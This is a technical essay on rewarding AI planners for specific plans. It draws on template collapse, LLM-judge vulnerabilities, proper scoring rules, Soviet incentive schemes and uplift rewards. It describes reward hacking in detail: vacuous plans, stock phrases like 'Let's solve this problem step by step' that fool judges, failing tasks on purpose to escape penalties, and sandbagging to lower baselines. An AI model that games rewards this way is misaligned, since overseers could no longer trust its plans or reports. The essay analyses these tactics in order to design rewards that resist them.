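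A planner faced with 64 equally common tasks might pick one of eight stock plans at random, whatever the task is. Its plans have 3 bits of entropy, all from variation within tasks. Another planner might always write the same plan for a given task and a different plan for each task. Its plans have 6 bits of entropy, all from differences between tasks. A monitor that measured only variation within tasks would score the stock planner at 3 bits and the useful planner at zero.

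#### The cross-scoring procedure

Wang and colleagues estimate how much reasoning depends on the input by sampling the reasoning several times for each input in a batch. They use the model itself to calculate how probable each sample would be given each input in the batch. A sample counts as a correct match if it is most probable given the input it came from.

When reasoning has become completely generic, matching is no better than chance, which is 1/64 (1.56%) in a batch of 64 inputs and 12.5% in a batch of eight, the size used in most of the experiments. Accuracy figures from batches of different sizes are therefore not comparable.

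A second, continuous version of the measure takes each sample's average log-probability per token given the true input and subtracts the corresponding average for an even mixture of all the inputs. The difference approaches zero as the reasoning becomes generic. Neither version requires an additional model.

In unfiltered training, matching accuracy declined well before the success rate did, while reasoning for the same input stayed highly varied. The reasoning also got shorter in all eight environments where the researchers tracked its length. Checking the format did not help, because some models with very generic reasoning still formatted their output almost perfectly.

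Across runs with different training settings, a version of the continuous measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success, while the correlations for the entropy measures ranged from −0.11 to −0.14. Dependence on the input therefore predicted success better, but a correlation of 0.39 leaves many exceptions, since reasoning can be specific to a puzzle and still be wrong. In one set of Sokoban experiments, a model with a matching accuracy of 0.36 solved 45% of the puzzles at its best, while another with an accuracy of 0.91 solved only 16%.

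#### Why reasoning becomes generic

Wang and colleagues trace template collapse to tasks on which every attempt earns a similar reward. On these tasks, the rewards differ too little to guide training, so the KL penalty and a bonus for varied output dominate the update. Both affect every task about equally, and they gradually erase the differences in the model's reasoning between tasks.

The researchers tested this by sorting Sokoban puzzles into four groups by reward variance and training a separate model on each group.

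| Variance of rewards | Puzzles solved | Dependence on the input |
|---|---|---|
| Highest quarter | 21.1% | 0.95 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 |
| Lowest quarter | 11.0% | 0.73 |

Their remedy is to rank the tasks in each batch by the variance of their rewards and train only on the top ones, usually those that together account for 90% of the total variance. With PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, this raised a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's average success on four tasks from 67.6% to 74.5%. Most of the gain came from Sokoban, where success rose from 12.9% to 28.9%. The average improved for every algorithm and model they tested, but some individual results got worse, such as success on FrozenLake with GRPO, which fell from 70.9% to 67.9%. Filtering also stopped helping on FrozenLake when at least 80% of the agent's moves were random,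 because the rewards then varied mostly by luck.

Filtering tasks by reward variance could backfire in a system with an adherence reward. If every attempt at the date bug succeeds but some break their plans, the total rewards differ, so the filter may keep that task. Training rewards vague plans most directly in groups of attempts like this. A developer could avoid the problem by calculating the variance from the outcome reward alone. Wang and colleagues also warn that a capable model could learn to inflate the variance of its rewards to get past the filter.

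Their experiments measured the reasoning before each action, not separate plans, and did not include a reward for adherence.

#### Applying the test to plans

For plans, a developer would collect one plan for each of 64 tasks and calculate how probable each plan is given each task. Plan V would be about as likely for one bug as for another, so matching it to its task would be a matter of chance. Early neural chatbots had a similar fault. They tended to answer "I don't know" to all kinds of messages, and that reply doesn't indicate which message prompted it.

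A planner could defeat the test by copying a few words from the task. "Look into the problem with 03/04/2026, make the needed changes and check that they work" obviously belongs to the date bug, but it rules out no more than plan V. To prevent this, the developer could hide any words the plan shares with the task, or use 64 bugs from the same part of the same program. A plan would then have to include something about the repair to stand out.

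The matching test will also flag some good plans. Writing a failing test first is good practice on most bugs, and a planner that recommends it every time may be right every time. Matching is therefore more useful for tracking a planner during training than for judging individual plans. A steady fall in matching accuracy on a fixed set of tasks would be a warning sign even if the ideal accuracy were unknown.

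### Asking a judge whether the plan is specific

The quickest method is to give the plan to an LLM judge with a rubric. Under the Plan Quality rubric from Jia and colleagues, a plan should have enough detail but not too much, and one flaw identified in the worked examples is failing to name the tools the agent should use. A judge that applied the rubric carefully should mark plan V down.

However, the rubric does not cover what a plan rules out, and the judge could not assess that from the plan alone. A plan that only lists the executor's habits is clear, feasible and detailed, so it could earn full marks. To recognise it as empty, the judge would need to know how the executor behaves without a plan, which a developer could show by including a few such runs in the judge's prompt.

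The judge's performance also depends heavily on the wording of its instructions. Given only the general definition of plan quality, it caught 33% of the plan errors that people had marked in the test runs. Instructions written by hand for this agent raised the figure to 52%, and automatically optimised ones raised it to 76%. People had marked only 14 such errors, so the exact percentages mean little.

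Making the judge more consistent would not solve this problem. The automatic rewriting that improved its consistency selected the prompts whose scores varied least when the judge scored the same plans again. A judge that gave every plan a 3 would be perfect by that standard.

#### Stock phrases that win rewards

A model can also learn during training to use phrases that a judge accepts for no good reason. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe discovering this when a training run collapsed. They were training a model to answer questions, with an LLM judge comparing each answer to a correct reference answer. The model stopped solving the problems and began to reply with openings such as "Thought process:" or "Let's solve this problem step by step.", which the judge kept marking as correct.

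They then tested ten empty replies, including a blank space and a colon, on five sets of questions. The table shows how often several judges accepted these replies.

| Judge | Average over all replies | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

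Ordinary validation would not have revealed the weakness, because on normal answers the 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge agreed with people nearly as well as GPT-4o did (a kappa of 0.88, compared with 0.90). The validation of the Plan Quality judge has the same gap.

Zhao and colleagues mostly fixed the problem with better training data. They took 20,000 model-written answers, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as incorrect. They then trained new judges on the fragments and 160,000 ordinary examples. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 0.1% of the empty replies on average and 2.9% in the worst case, and its agreement with people, measured by kappa, was 0.90. None of the ten test phrases appeared among the fragments, so the judge had learned something more general than a list of banned phrases.

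Other remedies were less dependable. Having the judge reason step by step and take a majority vote over five attempts lowered the large Qwen judge's average error from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the small one's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Hiding the question from the judge almost eliminated the errors on mathematics problems, but on a more general set of questions the large judge still accepted 50.1% of the empty replies. A judge of plans couldn't use this remedy, because it has to read the task to know whether the plan fits.

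Later work also found that retraining helps. In *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), a judge retrained to resist misleading text made an average of 42 false approvals during training on mathematics problems, compared with 655 for the original judge.

These studies tested answers rather than plans, and a judge with no reference answer may fail in other ways. But "Let's solve this problem step by step" is a vacuous plan, and several judges accepted it as a complete solution. A developer could adapt the remedy by cutting real plans down to their opening sentence and labelling them as empty. The baseline test could supply more examples, since it identifies plans that sound specific but only describe what the executor would do without a plan. The developer would need to repeat the check during training, as the planner finds new phrases that the judge accepts.

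### Which test catches which empty plan

The table assumes that judges and readers make no mistakes. "Yes" means the test would expose a plan with the fault in the first column. The developer has to apply every test to the frozen plan.

| Fault | Unplanned runs | Altered text | Prediction | Task matching | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague wording | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unless it names the task | Yes |
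| Steps that no run could fail | Yes | Only over many runs | Yes, with a comparison reader | Unless they name the task | Yes |
| Demanding but generic steps | No | No | No | Yes | If the rubric covers it |
| Escape clause after specific steps | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| The executor's habits, in specific words | Yes | No | If the reader knows the habits | If the habits never vary | If it has unplanned runs to compare |
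| Rewritten to match the work | Only if frozen | Only if frozen | Only if frozen | Only if frozen | Only if frozen |
| No plan at all | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the default score |

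## Which scoring rules reward a plan for being both precise and kept?

An overseer can read a plan as a forecast of what the executor will do. Vague forecasts are easy to get right, just as vague plans are easy to follow. For example, a forecast that the temperature will be between −40 and 50 degrees will almost never be wrong. Statisticians have worked out how to reward forecasts for being both accurate and informative, and Soviet planners once tried something similar with factory production targets.

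### Rewarding honest forecasts

A scoring rule assigns a forecast a number once the outcome is known. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a rule *proper* if no other report has a higher expected score than what the forecaster believes, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower one.

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70%. The Brier score, which is strictly proper, deducts the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none). The forecaster loses 0.21 points on average by stating 70% and 0.30 by stating 100%. If the reward is instead the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, stating 70% earns 0.58 on average and stating 100% earns 0.70, so this rule encourages false certainty.

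Gneiting and Raftery found a large effect of this kind in 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest. Each forecast was a bell curve whose width was a multiple of the spread among five computer predictions. That spread was too small, at 2.13 millibars against a typical error of 3.30. Four proper rules gave their best scores to curves between 1.62 and 2.41 times as wide as the spread. Two improper rules gave their best scores to curves 0.05 and 0.02 times as wide, which would have made the forecasts far too confident.

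Gneiting and Raftery argue that forecasters should aim to be as sharp as calibration allows. Forecasts are calibrated if events happen about as often as predicted, so that things forecast at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Sharpness is how narrowly a forecast concentrates its probability. Plan V, the vague plan for the date bug, is well calibrated if the planner says that the executor will almost certainly satisfy it, but it is not sharp.

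The interval score combines the two aims for a forecast of a single number. The forecaster gives a range from *l* to *u* that should miss the true value *x* with probability *δ*, divided equally between the two sides. The penalty is

$$(u - l) + \frac{2}{\delta}\,(\text{distance from } x \text{ to the range}),$$

where the distance is zero if *x* falls inside. Suppose a planner forecasts how many actions the executor will take on the date bug, with *δ* = 0.2, and the executor takes 22. A range of 0 to 100 costs 100 points. A range of 10 to 25 costs 15. A range of 15 to 16 costs 61, because it misses by six actions and each one costs ten points.

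A forecaster's ranges can have a good average width and accuracy even if it is most confident when it should be least confident. In a simulation, Gneiting and Raftery compared ways of making 95% prediction ranges for a process whose uncertainty changed over time. One method's ranges contained the true value 94.98% of the time and were the narrowest, with an average width of 3.79. The standard method's ranges averaged 4.00, but the narrower method had a higher average penalty, 10.64 compared with 9.55, because it shrank its range to a single point exactly when uncertainty was greatest. A planner could do something similar by making precise commitments about the bugs it understands least, so a developer should score each plan and not just check the averages.

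### Scoring a plan against the baseline

A proper rule is not enough by itself, because a planner chooses what to forecast when it writes the plan. The logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. In the illustrative figures for the date bug, the executor satisfies the empty plan V in 98% of runs and the specific plan S in 60%. With honest forecasts, plan V averages −0.14 bits and plan S −0.97, so the planner would again do better with plan V.

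The remedy is to subtract the score that the unplanned baseline would have earned as a forecast. The planner states a probability *r* that the executor will keep the plan. If *q* is the share of unplanned runs that satisfy it, the reward is

$$\log_2 \frac{r}{q} \ \text{ if the executor keeps the plan}, \qquad \log_2 \frac{1-r}{1-q} \ \text{ if it does not.}$$

| Plan | Stated probability | Baseline | Bits if kept | Bits if broken | Average |
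|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.60 | 0.10 | +2.58 | −1.17 | 1.08 |
| V | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Plan V now earns nothing, however reliably the executor satisfies it. Lying about plan S doesn't help either. If the true probability is 0.60, stating 0.90 lowers the planner's average score to 0.63 bits, and stating 0.30 lowers it to 0.81.

Subtracting the baseline keeps the rule proper because *q* does not depend on the number the planner states. Meteorologists often also divide the improvement over a reference forecast by the improvement a perfect forecast would have made. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such "skill scores" are generally improper, so a developer should not convert the bits into a percentage of the maximum.

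For an honest planner whose executor keeps the plan with probability *A*, the average reward is

$$D(A \,\|\, q) = A \log_2 \frac{A}{q} + (1 - A) \log_2 \frac{1 - A}{1 - q}.$$

This is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's probability under the first distribution to its probability under the second, averaged over the first distribution. It is zero if the distributions are the same and positive otherwise. A planner that states *r* instead of *A* loses *D*(*A* ‖ *r*) on average. If the executor always keeps the plan, the divergence equals the plan's content, −log₂ *q*, which is 3.3 bits for plan S. Plan S scores 2.2 bits less than that because the executor doesn't always keep it.

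The rule also rewards a planner for investigating before it commits. Suppose plan S works in half of all repositories, where the executor keeps it 95% of the time, and fits badly in the other half, where the executor keeps it 25% of the time. A planner that can't tell the two kinds of repository apart states a 0.60 probability that the plan will be kept, and scores 1.08 bits on average. One that reads the code first can state 0.95 or 0.25, and averages 1.51 bits. An ordinary adherence reward would average 0.60 for both planners. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that all proper rules encourage honest reports, but some give a stronger incentive to gather information that takes effort to obtain.

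However, the rule does not guarantee that the executor will usually keep the plan. Suppose each step has 2 bits of content and the executor completes each one independently with probability 0.9. A four-step plan then has a 66% chance of success and earns 4.3 bits. A ten-step plan has a 35% chance and earns 6.0, the maximum for steps of this kind. The overseer would at least see the 35% in advance. A developer who needs plans that the executor reliably keeps would have to penalize broken plans more heavily or set a minimum probability of success.

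### When a forecast affects the result

Most theory about scoring rules assumes that forecasters can't influence the events they predict, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. This assumption fails for plans, because a plan is supposed to influence the executor.

The developer can easily solve part of the problem by showing the executor the plan without its probability, since an executor that read "60% likely to be kept" might treat the steps as optional. The number then can't affect the work, and for any particular plan the honest probability gets the highest expected score. Boeken and colleagues use a similar idea when they ask for forecasts conditional on whatever transmits the forecast's influence. They prove that ordinary proper rules can still fail to elicit correct forecasts,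 because a forecaster may influence which condition comes about. The planner likewise chooses which plan the executor receives, and an honest probability doesn't make that plan a good choice. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) similarly finds that strictly proper rules give experts a reason to manipulate the world with their predictions.

A model that both writes and executes the plan could game the rule even more easily by writing plan V, stating a 1% chance of keeping it, and then giving up before changing anything. Unplanned runs give up only 2% of the time, so the rule would award log₂(0.99/0.02), or about 5.6 bits, for predicting this failure.

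*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) studies the same trick in models that answer questions and state their confidence. Its reward is 1 point for a correct answer, minus the Brier penalty. If a model honestly states a confidence of *p*, its expected reward is *p*², so an answer more likely to be correct always gives a higher expected reward. If the logarithmic score (in natural logarithms) replaced the Brier penalty, a model with an even chance of being correct would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It could get 0 by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it.

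The Brier version worked well in training. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with it answered 62.1% of questions correctly, compared with 63.0% for a model rewarded only for correct answers. The average gap between its confidence and accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the other model.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found that models learn to fail on some questions when failing earns more reward. They also proved a general test for whether a rule avoids this problem. Applied to the log-ratio reward for plans, the test shows that a planner gains from a higher chance of keeping the plan when that chance is above the baseline *q*, but loses from it when the chance is below *q*. A developer can therefore remove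 the incentive to fail by treating any stated probability below *q* as equal to *q*, which makes the reward zero.

Under the logarithmic score, a planner that states 100% and is wrong loses infinitely many bits. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025), which uses this score to train language models to state their confidence, adds a small constant to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. For plans, the developer could refuse forecasts above, say, 99%.

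### The Soviet bonus scheme

Soviet factory managers earned bonuses for meeting a target, so they tried to convince planners that they could produce less than they really could. The planners could not abolish targets and pay for output instead, because other factories needed to know in advance what they would receive. A reform that began in 1971 made the bonus depend on how ambitious the target was as well as on its fulfilment. Weitzman analysed the scheme in *The New Soviet Incentive Model* (1976).

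The planners begin by proposing a tentative target *ȳ* with a bonus *B̄* for meeting it. The factory then picks its own target *ŷ*, which changes the planned bonus to

$$\hat{B} = \bar{B} + \beta(\hat{y} - \bar{y}).$$

After the factory has produced *y*, it receives

$$B = \begin{cases} \hat{B} + \alpha(y - \hat{y}) & \text{if } y \ge \hat{y}, \\ \hat{B} - \gamma(\hat{y} - y) & \text{if } y < \hat{y}, \end{cases} \qquad 0 < \alpha < \beta < \gamma.$$

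A unit that the factory promised and delivered earns *β*, while a unit that it delivered without promising earns only *α*. A unit that it promised but failed to deliver incurs a penalty of *γ*, which is more than the promise earned. A manager who knew exactly what the factory could produce would therefore set the target at that amount.

When output is uncertain, the manager has to weigh the two kinds of error. Raising the target by one small unit always adds *β* to the planned bonus. It takes away *α* if output exceeds the target and *γ* if output falls short. The best target is the one at which these effects balance:

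$$\beta = \alpha\,P(\text{met}) + \gamma\,P(\text{missed}), \qquad \text{so} \qquad P(\text{missed}) = \frac{\beta - \alpha}{\gamma - \alpha}.$$

With *α* = 0.2, *β* = 0.5 and *γ* = 1.1, the expected bonus is highest when the chance of missing the target is 0.3/0.9, or one third. Suppose output is equally likely to be anywhere from 80 to 110 units, and the tentative target is 80 with a bonus of 10. The expected bonus is 13.0 if the manager keeps the target of 80, 14.5 with a target of 90, which the factory misses a third of the time, and 8.5 with a target of 110.

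The scheme is also a proper scoring rule, because it fits Gneiting and Raftery's general form for scoring forecasts of a quantile, the value below which a chosen share of outcomes falls. The manager reports the value that he expects output to fall below one time in three. Weitzman shows that risk-averse managers report lower targets.

Managers can also work harder to meet a target. Suppose extra effort costs the equivalent of 0.8 per unit of output, less than the penalty of 1.1. A manager who is falling short will then make the effort, and 0.8 replaces *γ* in the formula. The chosen target rises to 95, the middle of the range of output without extra effort. The target is also more useful to the planners, because the factory always meets it.

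Weitzman recommends setting *β* in proportion to the value of a promised unit, *α* to the value of an unexpected one, and *γ* to the harm done by an unexpected shortage.

#### The ratchet

Weitzman's analysis leaves out how this year's results affect the next plan. If planners raise the target after a good year, the factory has a reason to underperform. The reform tried to weaken this incentive by fixing the coefficients in advance for five years, which Weitzman thought would reduce the problem but not remove it. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, modelled planners who can't commit to future terms and concluded that a factory may hide its abilities under the new scheme too. According to university lecture slides from AUEB, the scheme failed in practice because of the ratchet effect. Weitzman had only sporadic reports of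 how it was working, so the scheme has better support as theory than as policy.

### From factory targets to plans

Some plans for language models are single numbers. In *SelfBudgeter* (2025), the model states, before answering, how many tokens it will use. Rewarding only a match to the budget would favour whichever budget was easiest to match, so the training also penalises large budgets. Weitzman's scheme would suit this task if the developer treated tokens saved as the output. The model would gain from promising a short answer, gain less from savings it hadn't promised, and lose most if it exceeded its budget.

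Scoring promised and unpromised work differently also makes sense for ordinary plans. An overseer who knows in advance that the executor will change the parser can object or warn the users. A useful change is worth less if the overseer learns about it only afterwards, and failing to write a promised test may do harm if somebody relied on it.

But there is no natural unit for measuring how ambitious a plan to fix the date bug is. If the developer rewarded the number of promised steps, the planner could pad the plan with trivial ones. Bits of information are a better unit, because trivial steps contain none. Even so, an overseer doesn't necessarily want more bits the way a factory's customers presumably want more of its product.

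A counterpart to the ratchet arises when training improves the executor's habits until half of its unplanned runs satisfy plan S. If the developer updates the baseline to 0.50, the same 60% adherence earns 0.03 bits instead of 1.08, so the system loses nearly all of its reward for planning even though it has become better at the job. If the developer keeps the old baseline of 0.10, a plan that the executor completely ignores still earns 0.74 bits, because half of the runs satisfy it by habit.

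A manager might deliberately underperform this year to get an easier target next year. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces each attempt according to its own reward, so it doesn't directly teach a model to keep its future baseline low. The risk would be greater if a model understood how the developer set the baseline, or if the training reward covered several rounds of planning. To reduce it, the developer could keep the baseline fixed during each training stage and update it only between stages, accepting some error within each stage.

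### Pointless precision

Rewarding bits stops a planner from profiting by saying nothing, but it creates an incentive to make odd promises that are easy to keep. Consider this plan for the date bug: "Name the new test `purple_heron`, edit the files in reverse alphabetical order, and leave exactly three blank lines after `parse_date`." Suppose that one unplanned run in 1,000 would satisfy it and that the executor keeps it 95% of the time when asked. Then

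$$D(0.95 \,\|\, 0.001) \approx 9.2 \text{ bits},$$

more than eight times the reward for plan S. Nothing in the plan helps anybody fix the bug, and the overseer learns only trivia.

Suppose the distraction lowers the success rate to 50%, compared with 70% for plan S. If the reward is 1 for success plus *μ* for each bit, the odd plan scores higher on average when 0.50 + 9.18*μ* > 0.70 + 1.08*μ*, or when *μ* is above about 0.025. If the odd plan doesn't lower the success rate, it scores higher at any positive *μ*. Making *μ* very small gives only limited protection because, when every attempt in a group succeeds, GRPO can cancel *μ* just as it cancels *λ*.

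#### A cap on bits

The developer could limit the reward for a plan, but some ways of doing this distort the planner's forecasts. Suppose the reward for keeping a plan is capped at 3 bits. With a baseline of 0.001, the planner reaches the cap by stating a probability of only 0.008. Stating 0.95 would add nothing if the executor kept the plan and would lose 4.3 bits if it did not. The planner would therefore state a uselessly low probability for a plan that it expected the executor to keep.

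Counting any baseline *q* below 1/8 as 1/8 works better. A plan can still earn at most 3 bits, but the planner again does best by stating the true probability. The rule against forecasts below the baseline must also use the raised figure, or the planner could earn bits by predicting that the executor will ignore an odd plan. The developer also doesn't have to estimate tiny baselines.

With the limit, the odd plan still earns more than plan S (2.57 bits against 0.91) because it is easier for the executor to keep. The drawback of the limit is that the planner gets no credit for useful detail beyond 3 bits, which may be too little for a large task.

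#### A gate on the outcome

Another option is to count the bits only when the executor completes the task. The table shows how much each safeguard helps, assuming that task success and adherence are independent.

| Safeguard | Expected reward for plan S | Expected reward for the odd plan | Odd plan wins when *μ* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 + 1.08*μ* | 0.50 + 9.18*μ* | 0.025 |
| Gate on success | 0.70 + 0.76*μ* | 0.50 + 4.59*μ* | 0.05 |
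| Baseline of at least 1/8 | 0.70 + 0.91*μ* | 0.50 + 2.57*μ* | 0.12 |
| Both | 0.70 + 0.63*μ* | 0.50 + 1.29*μ* | 0.31 |

With both safeguards, the reward per bit can be about twelve times as high before the odd plan wins. The safeguards don't help if the odd promises are harmless, because both plans then pass the gate equally often.

The gate also distorts the forecast, because only successful runs count. Suppose the executor keeps plan S in 60% of runs, and fixes the bug in 80% of those runs and 55% of the others, so the overall success rate is still 70%. Among successful runs, it kept the plan 69% of the time. The planner therefore does best by stating 0.69, although the overseer wants the true figure of 0.60.

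Worse, a system that has already broken its plan can escape the penalty by failing the task. Without the limit on the baseline, the penalty for breaking an odd plan is 4.3 bits, so failing scores better if *μ* is above 0.23. Tan and colleagues warn about this kind of incentive. The developer could penalize failed runs too, but the planner would then score best by stating 0.55 for plan S, which is too low.

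#### Credit only for details the overseer asked for

The overseer could instead decide in advance which questions a plan should answer. For the date bug, these might be which functions the executor will change, which input its new test will use, and whether American customers will notice a difference. The planner assigns probabilities to the answers, and the developer compares them with the answers from unplanned runs. Predicting the test's name or the number of blank lines earns nothing.

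This is closer to ordinary forecasting, because the planner no longer chooses the question. Suppose 62.5% of unplanned runs change only `parse_date`, and another 25% also change a helper function. A planner that gives these outcomes probabilities of 90% and 8% earns 0.53 bits if the executor changes only `parse_date`, and loses 1.64 bits if the executor also changes a helper function. A vague plan earns nothing, since it gives the planner no reason to depart from the baseline probabilities.

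The overseer could also give important questions more weight. Snowberger's (1977) comment on *The New Soviet Incentive Model* extended Weitzman's analysis to several objectives. Similarly, a developer could reward advance notice of a database change more than advance notice of the choice of test input. But somebody has to write the questions before the work starts, and in an unfamiliar program the most important fact might be one that nobody thought to ask about, such as a second parser in another file.

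A planner could still raise its score by choosing a strange answer to a sensible question. If only 1% of unplanned runs fix the date bug by changing how the program displays dates, a planner that commits to this approach with 95% confidence scores 6.6 bits if the executor follows the plan. This approach is more likely than a strange test name to make the hidden tests fail, so the outcome reward partly discourages it. The overseer can also reject it before the work begins, because the planner must state it in answer to a question the overseer cares about.

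## Can a plan be rewarded for the difference it makes?

The reward in bits pays a plan for changing what the executor does, even if the change is useless. A developer could instead reward a plan for changing how often the executor succeeds. A plan's uplift is the executor's success rate with the plan minus its success rate without one:

$$U(p) = P(\text{success} \mid p) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{no plan}).$$

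In the illustrative figures for the date bug, the executor succeeds in 70% of runs with the specific plan S and 65% with the empty plan V. Suppose it also succeeds in 65% of runs with no plan. Plan S then has an uplift of 5 points and plan V has none. The odd plan about `purple_heron` lowered the success rate to 50%, so its uplift is −15 points despite its 9.2 bits.

A vacuous plan can do little to raise the success rate. Suppose an executor following a plan performs just as it does in unplanned runs that happen to satisfy that plan. If the unplanned success rate is *s*₀ and the plan allows a share *q* of unplanned runs, the success rate with the plan is at most *s*₀/*q*, even if the plan excludes only failures. For plan V, the limit is 0.65/0.98, or 66.3%, so its uplift is at most 1.3 points. Plan S has a *q* of 0.10, so the formula gives no limit below 100%. A vacuous plan can exceed its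 limit only if its wording affects the work in a way the plan doesn't state, for instance by making the executor more careful.

### EAGLET

Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish*, used a method they call EAGLET to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write plans for other agents. First, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote plans based on records of successful runs. Two executors then attempted each task with and without the plan. One was an ordinary Llama model, and the other was a stronger version already trained on the tasks with reinforcement learning. The researchers discarded any plan that lowered either executor's score and fine-tuned the planner on the rest.

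They then trained the planner with GRPO, comparing eight plans for each task while both executors stayed fixed. For each executor, a plan earns

$$G = \begin{cases} (1 + \alpha)^{n - m} & \text{if the score is higher with the plan}, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}, \end{cases}$$

where *n* is the number of steps the executor took without the plan, *m* is the number it took with the plan, and *α* is 0.2. The planner receives the sum for the two executors plus a point for correct format. Unlike PilotRL's planner, it gains nothing directly from being easy to follow.

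The bonus for speed can be large. If an executor fails after 30 steps without the plan and succeeds in 16 with it, the plan earns a reward of 1.2¹⁴, or about 12.8. A plan that turns failure into success without changing the number of steps earns 1.

The researchers tested the planner on ALFWorld (household tasks), ScienceWorld (simulated school science experiments) and WebShop (simulated online shopping). The table gives average scores out of 100.

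| Executor | Without a plan | With an EAGLET plan |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 82.2 |
| GPT-5 | 84.5 | 88.1 |

The planner trained with only two executors, both Llama models, so the gains for the GPT models suggest that it learned more than how those two models behave.

To see which parts of the reward mattered, the researchers trained other planners and tested them on ALFWorld with GPT-4.1 as the executor.

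| What the planner's reward measured | Score |
|---|---|
| Gains for both executors | 84.0 |
| Gains for the weaker executor only | 82.7 |
| The weaker executor's score, with no comparison | 81.5 |
| Gains for the stronger executor only | 80.0 |
| Nothing (fine-tuning only) | 79.6 |

Rewarding a plan for how much it improved the executor's score worked better than rewarding the score itself, but only when the reward included the weaker executor. Si and colleagues explain that a capable executor can complete a task despite a poor plan, so the poor plan earns a high reward. Comparing each run with one that had no plan should prevent this, but a comparison between two single runs depends heavily on luck.

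On a task that the executor either passes or fails, a plan shows a gain with probability *s*₁(1 − *s*₀), where *s*₁ is the success rate with the plan and *s*₀ the rate without it. For the date bug, the empty plan V would show a gain in 23% of comparisons and the useful plan S in 25%, so V would earn almost as much reward as S.

In ALFWorld rooms like those used in training, EAGLET's plans raised the weaker executor's success rate from 22.9% to 54.3%. If every task were equally hard, a plan this useful would show a gain in 42% of comparisons, and an empty plan in 18%. The stronger executor improved only from 85.2% to 88.6%, so the corresponding figures would be 13.1% and 12.6%, which hardly distinguishes useful plans from empty ones.

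Luck affects recent models too. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) includes two runs each of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on 215 puzzles with identical prompts. Overall accuracy changed by at most 1.4 points between runs, but between 9 and 13 puzzles changed from wrong to right, and about as many from right to wrong. If the second run had included an empty plan, it would have received credit for 4% to 6% of the puzzles.

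The comparison between rewarding gains and rewarding scores is uncertain. The ALFWorld test has 274 tasks, so the 2.5-point difference amounts to about seven tasks, although each result averages several runs.

### TraceLift

TraceLift, from Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, uses more runs to estimate uplift and combines the estimate with a quality score. The planner writes reasoning for a mathematics or programming problem, and a frozen executor from the same model family uses that reasoning to produce the answer. The reward is

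$$R = 0.5\,V + 0.5\,Q\,\hat{U}.$$

Here *V* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, *Q* is a quality score between 0 and 1, and *Û* is the estimated uplift. In the main experiments, *Û* is the success rate over three runs with the reasoning minus the success rate over three runs without it.

A separate model assigns the quality score after reading only the problem and the reasoning. The researchers trained it on 6,000 problems, each with one good piece of reasoning and several deliberately flawed versions. Some flawed versions resemble empty plans, such as a vague outline of a program or wordy filler about a mathematics problem. On new mathematics problems, the model ranked the good reasoning above the filler 99.3% of the time, even though the filler averaged 235 words and the good reasoning 50.

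Since the success rate with the reasoning is *s*₀ + *U*, the expected reward is

$$0.5\,s_0 + 0.5\,(1 + Q)\,U.$$

If the uplift is zero, the quality score makes no difference. If the uplift is negative, a higher quality score lowers the reward, so a planner can't raise its reward with reasoning that looks good but misleads the executor. With a quality score of 0.9, plan S would earn 0.373 on average, while plan V would earn 0.325 whatever its quality score. If the reward added the quality score instead of multiplying it by uplift, a judge could put plan V ahead by mistakenly giving it full marks. Plan V would then earn 0.825 and plan S 0.800.

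The multiplication matters because subtracting the baseline alone has no effect in GRPO. Han and colleagues prove that any amount common to all attempts at a task cancels when training compares them, and *s*₀ is such an amount. A reward for uplift alone would therefore rank plans for the same task exactly as a reward for success would. A vacuous plan with no uplift could also earn an above-average reward if the other plans in its group made success less likely.

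The researchers compared several rewards by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen planner on programming problems.

| Reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None (untrained planner) | 50.5% |
| Success only | 52.3% |
| Success plus quality | 51.6% |
| Quality times uplift, without success | 52.7% |
| Success plus uplift times an ordinary LLM judge's score | 51.5% |
| Full TraceLift reward | 54.9% |

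Adding quality without uplift did not help, which fits the concern that well-written reasoning can be useless to the executor. The ordinary LLM judge failed for a different reason. It gave full marks to 573 of 600 pieces of reasoning, so its scores could rarely separate good reasoning from bad. Adding such nearly constant scores to the success reward should barely change how reasoning is ranked, yet the result was 0.7 points lower than with success alone. Differences of that size in the table may therefore mean little.

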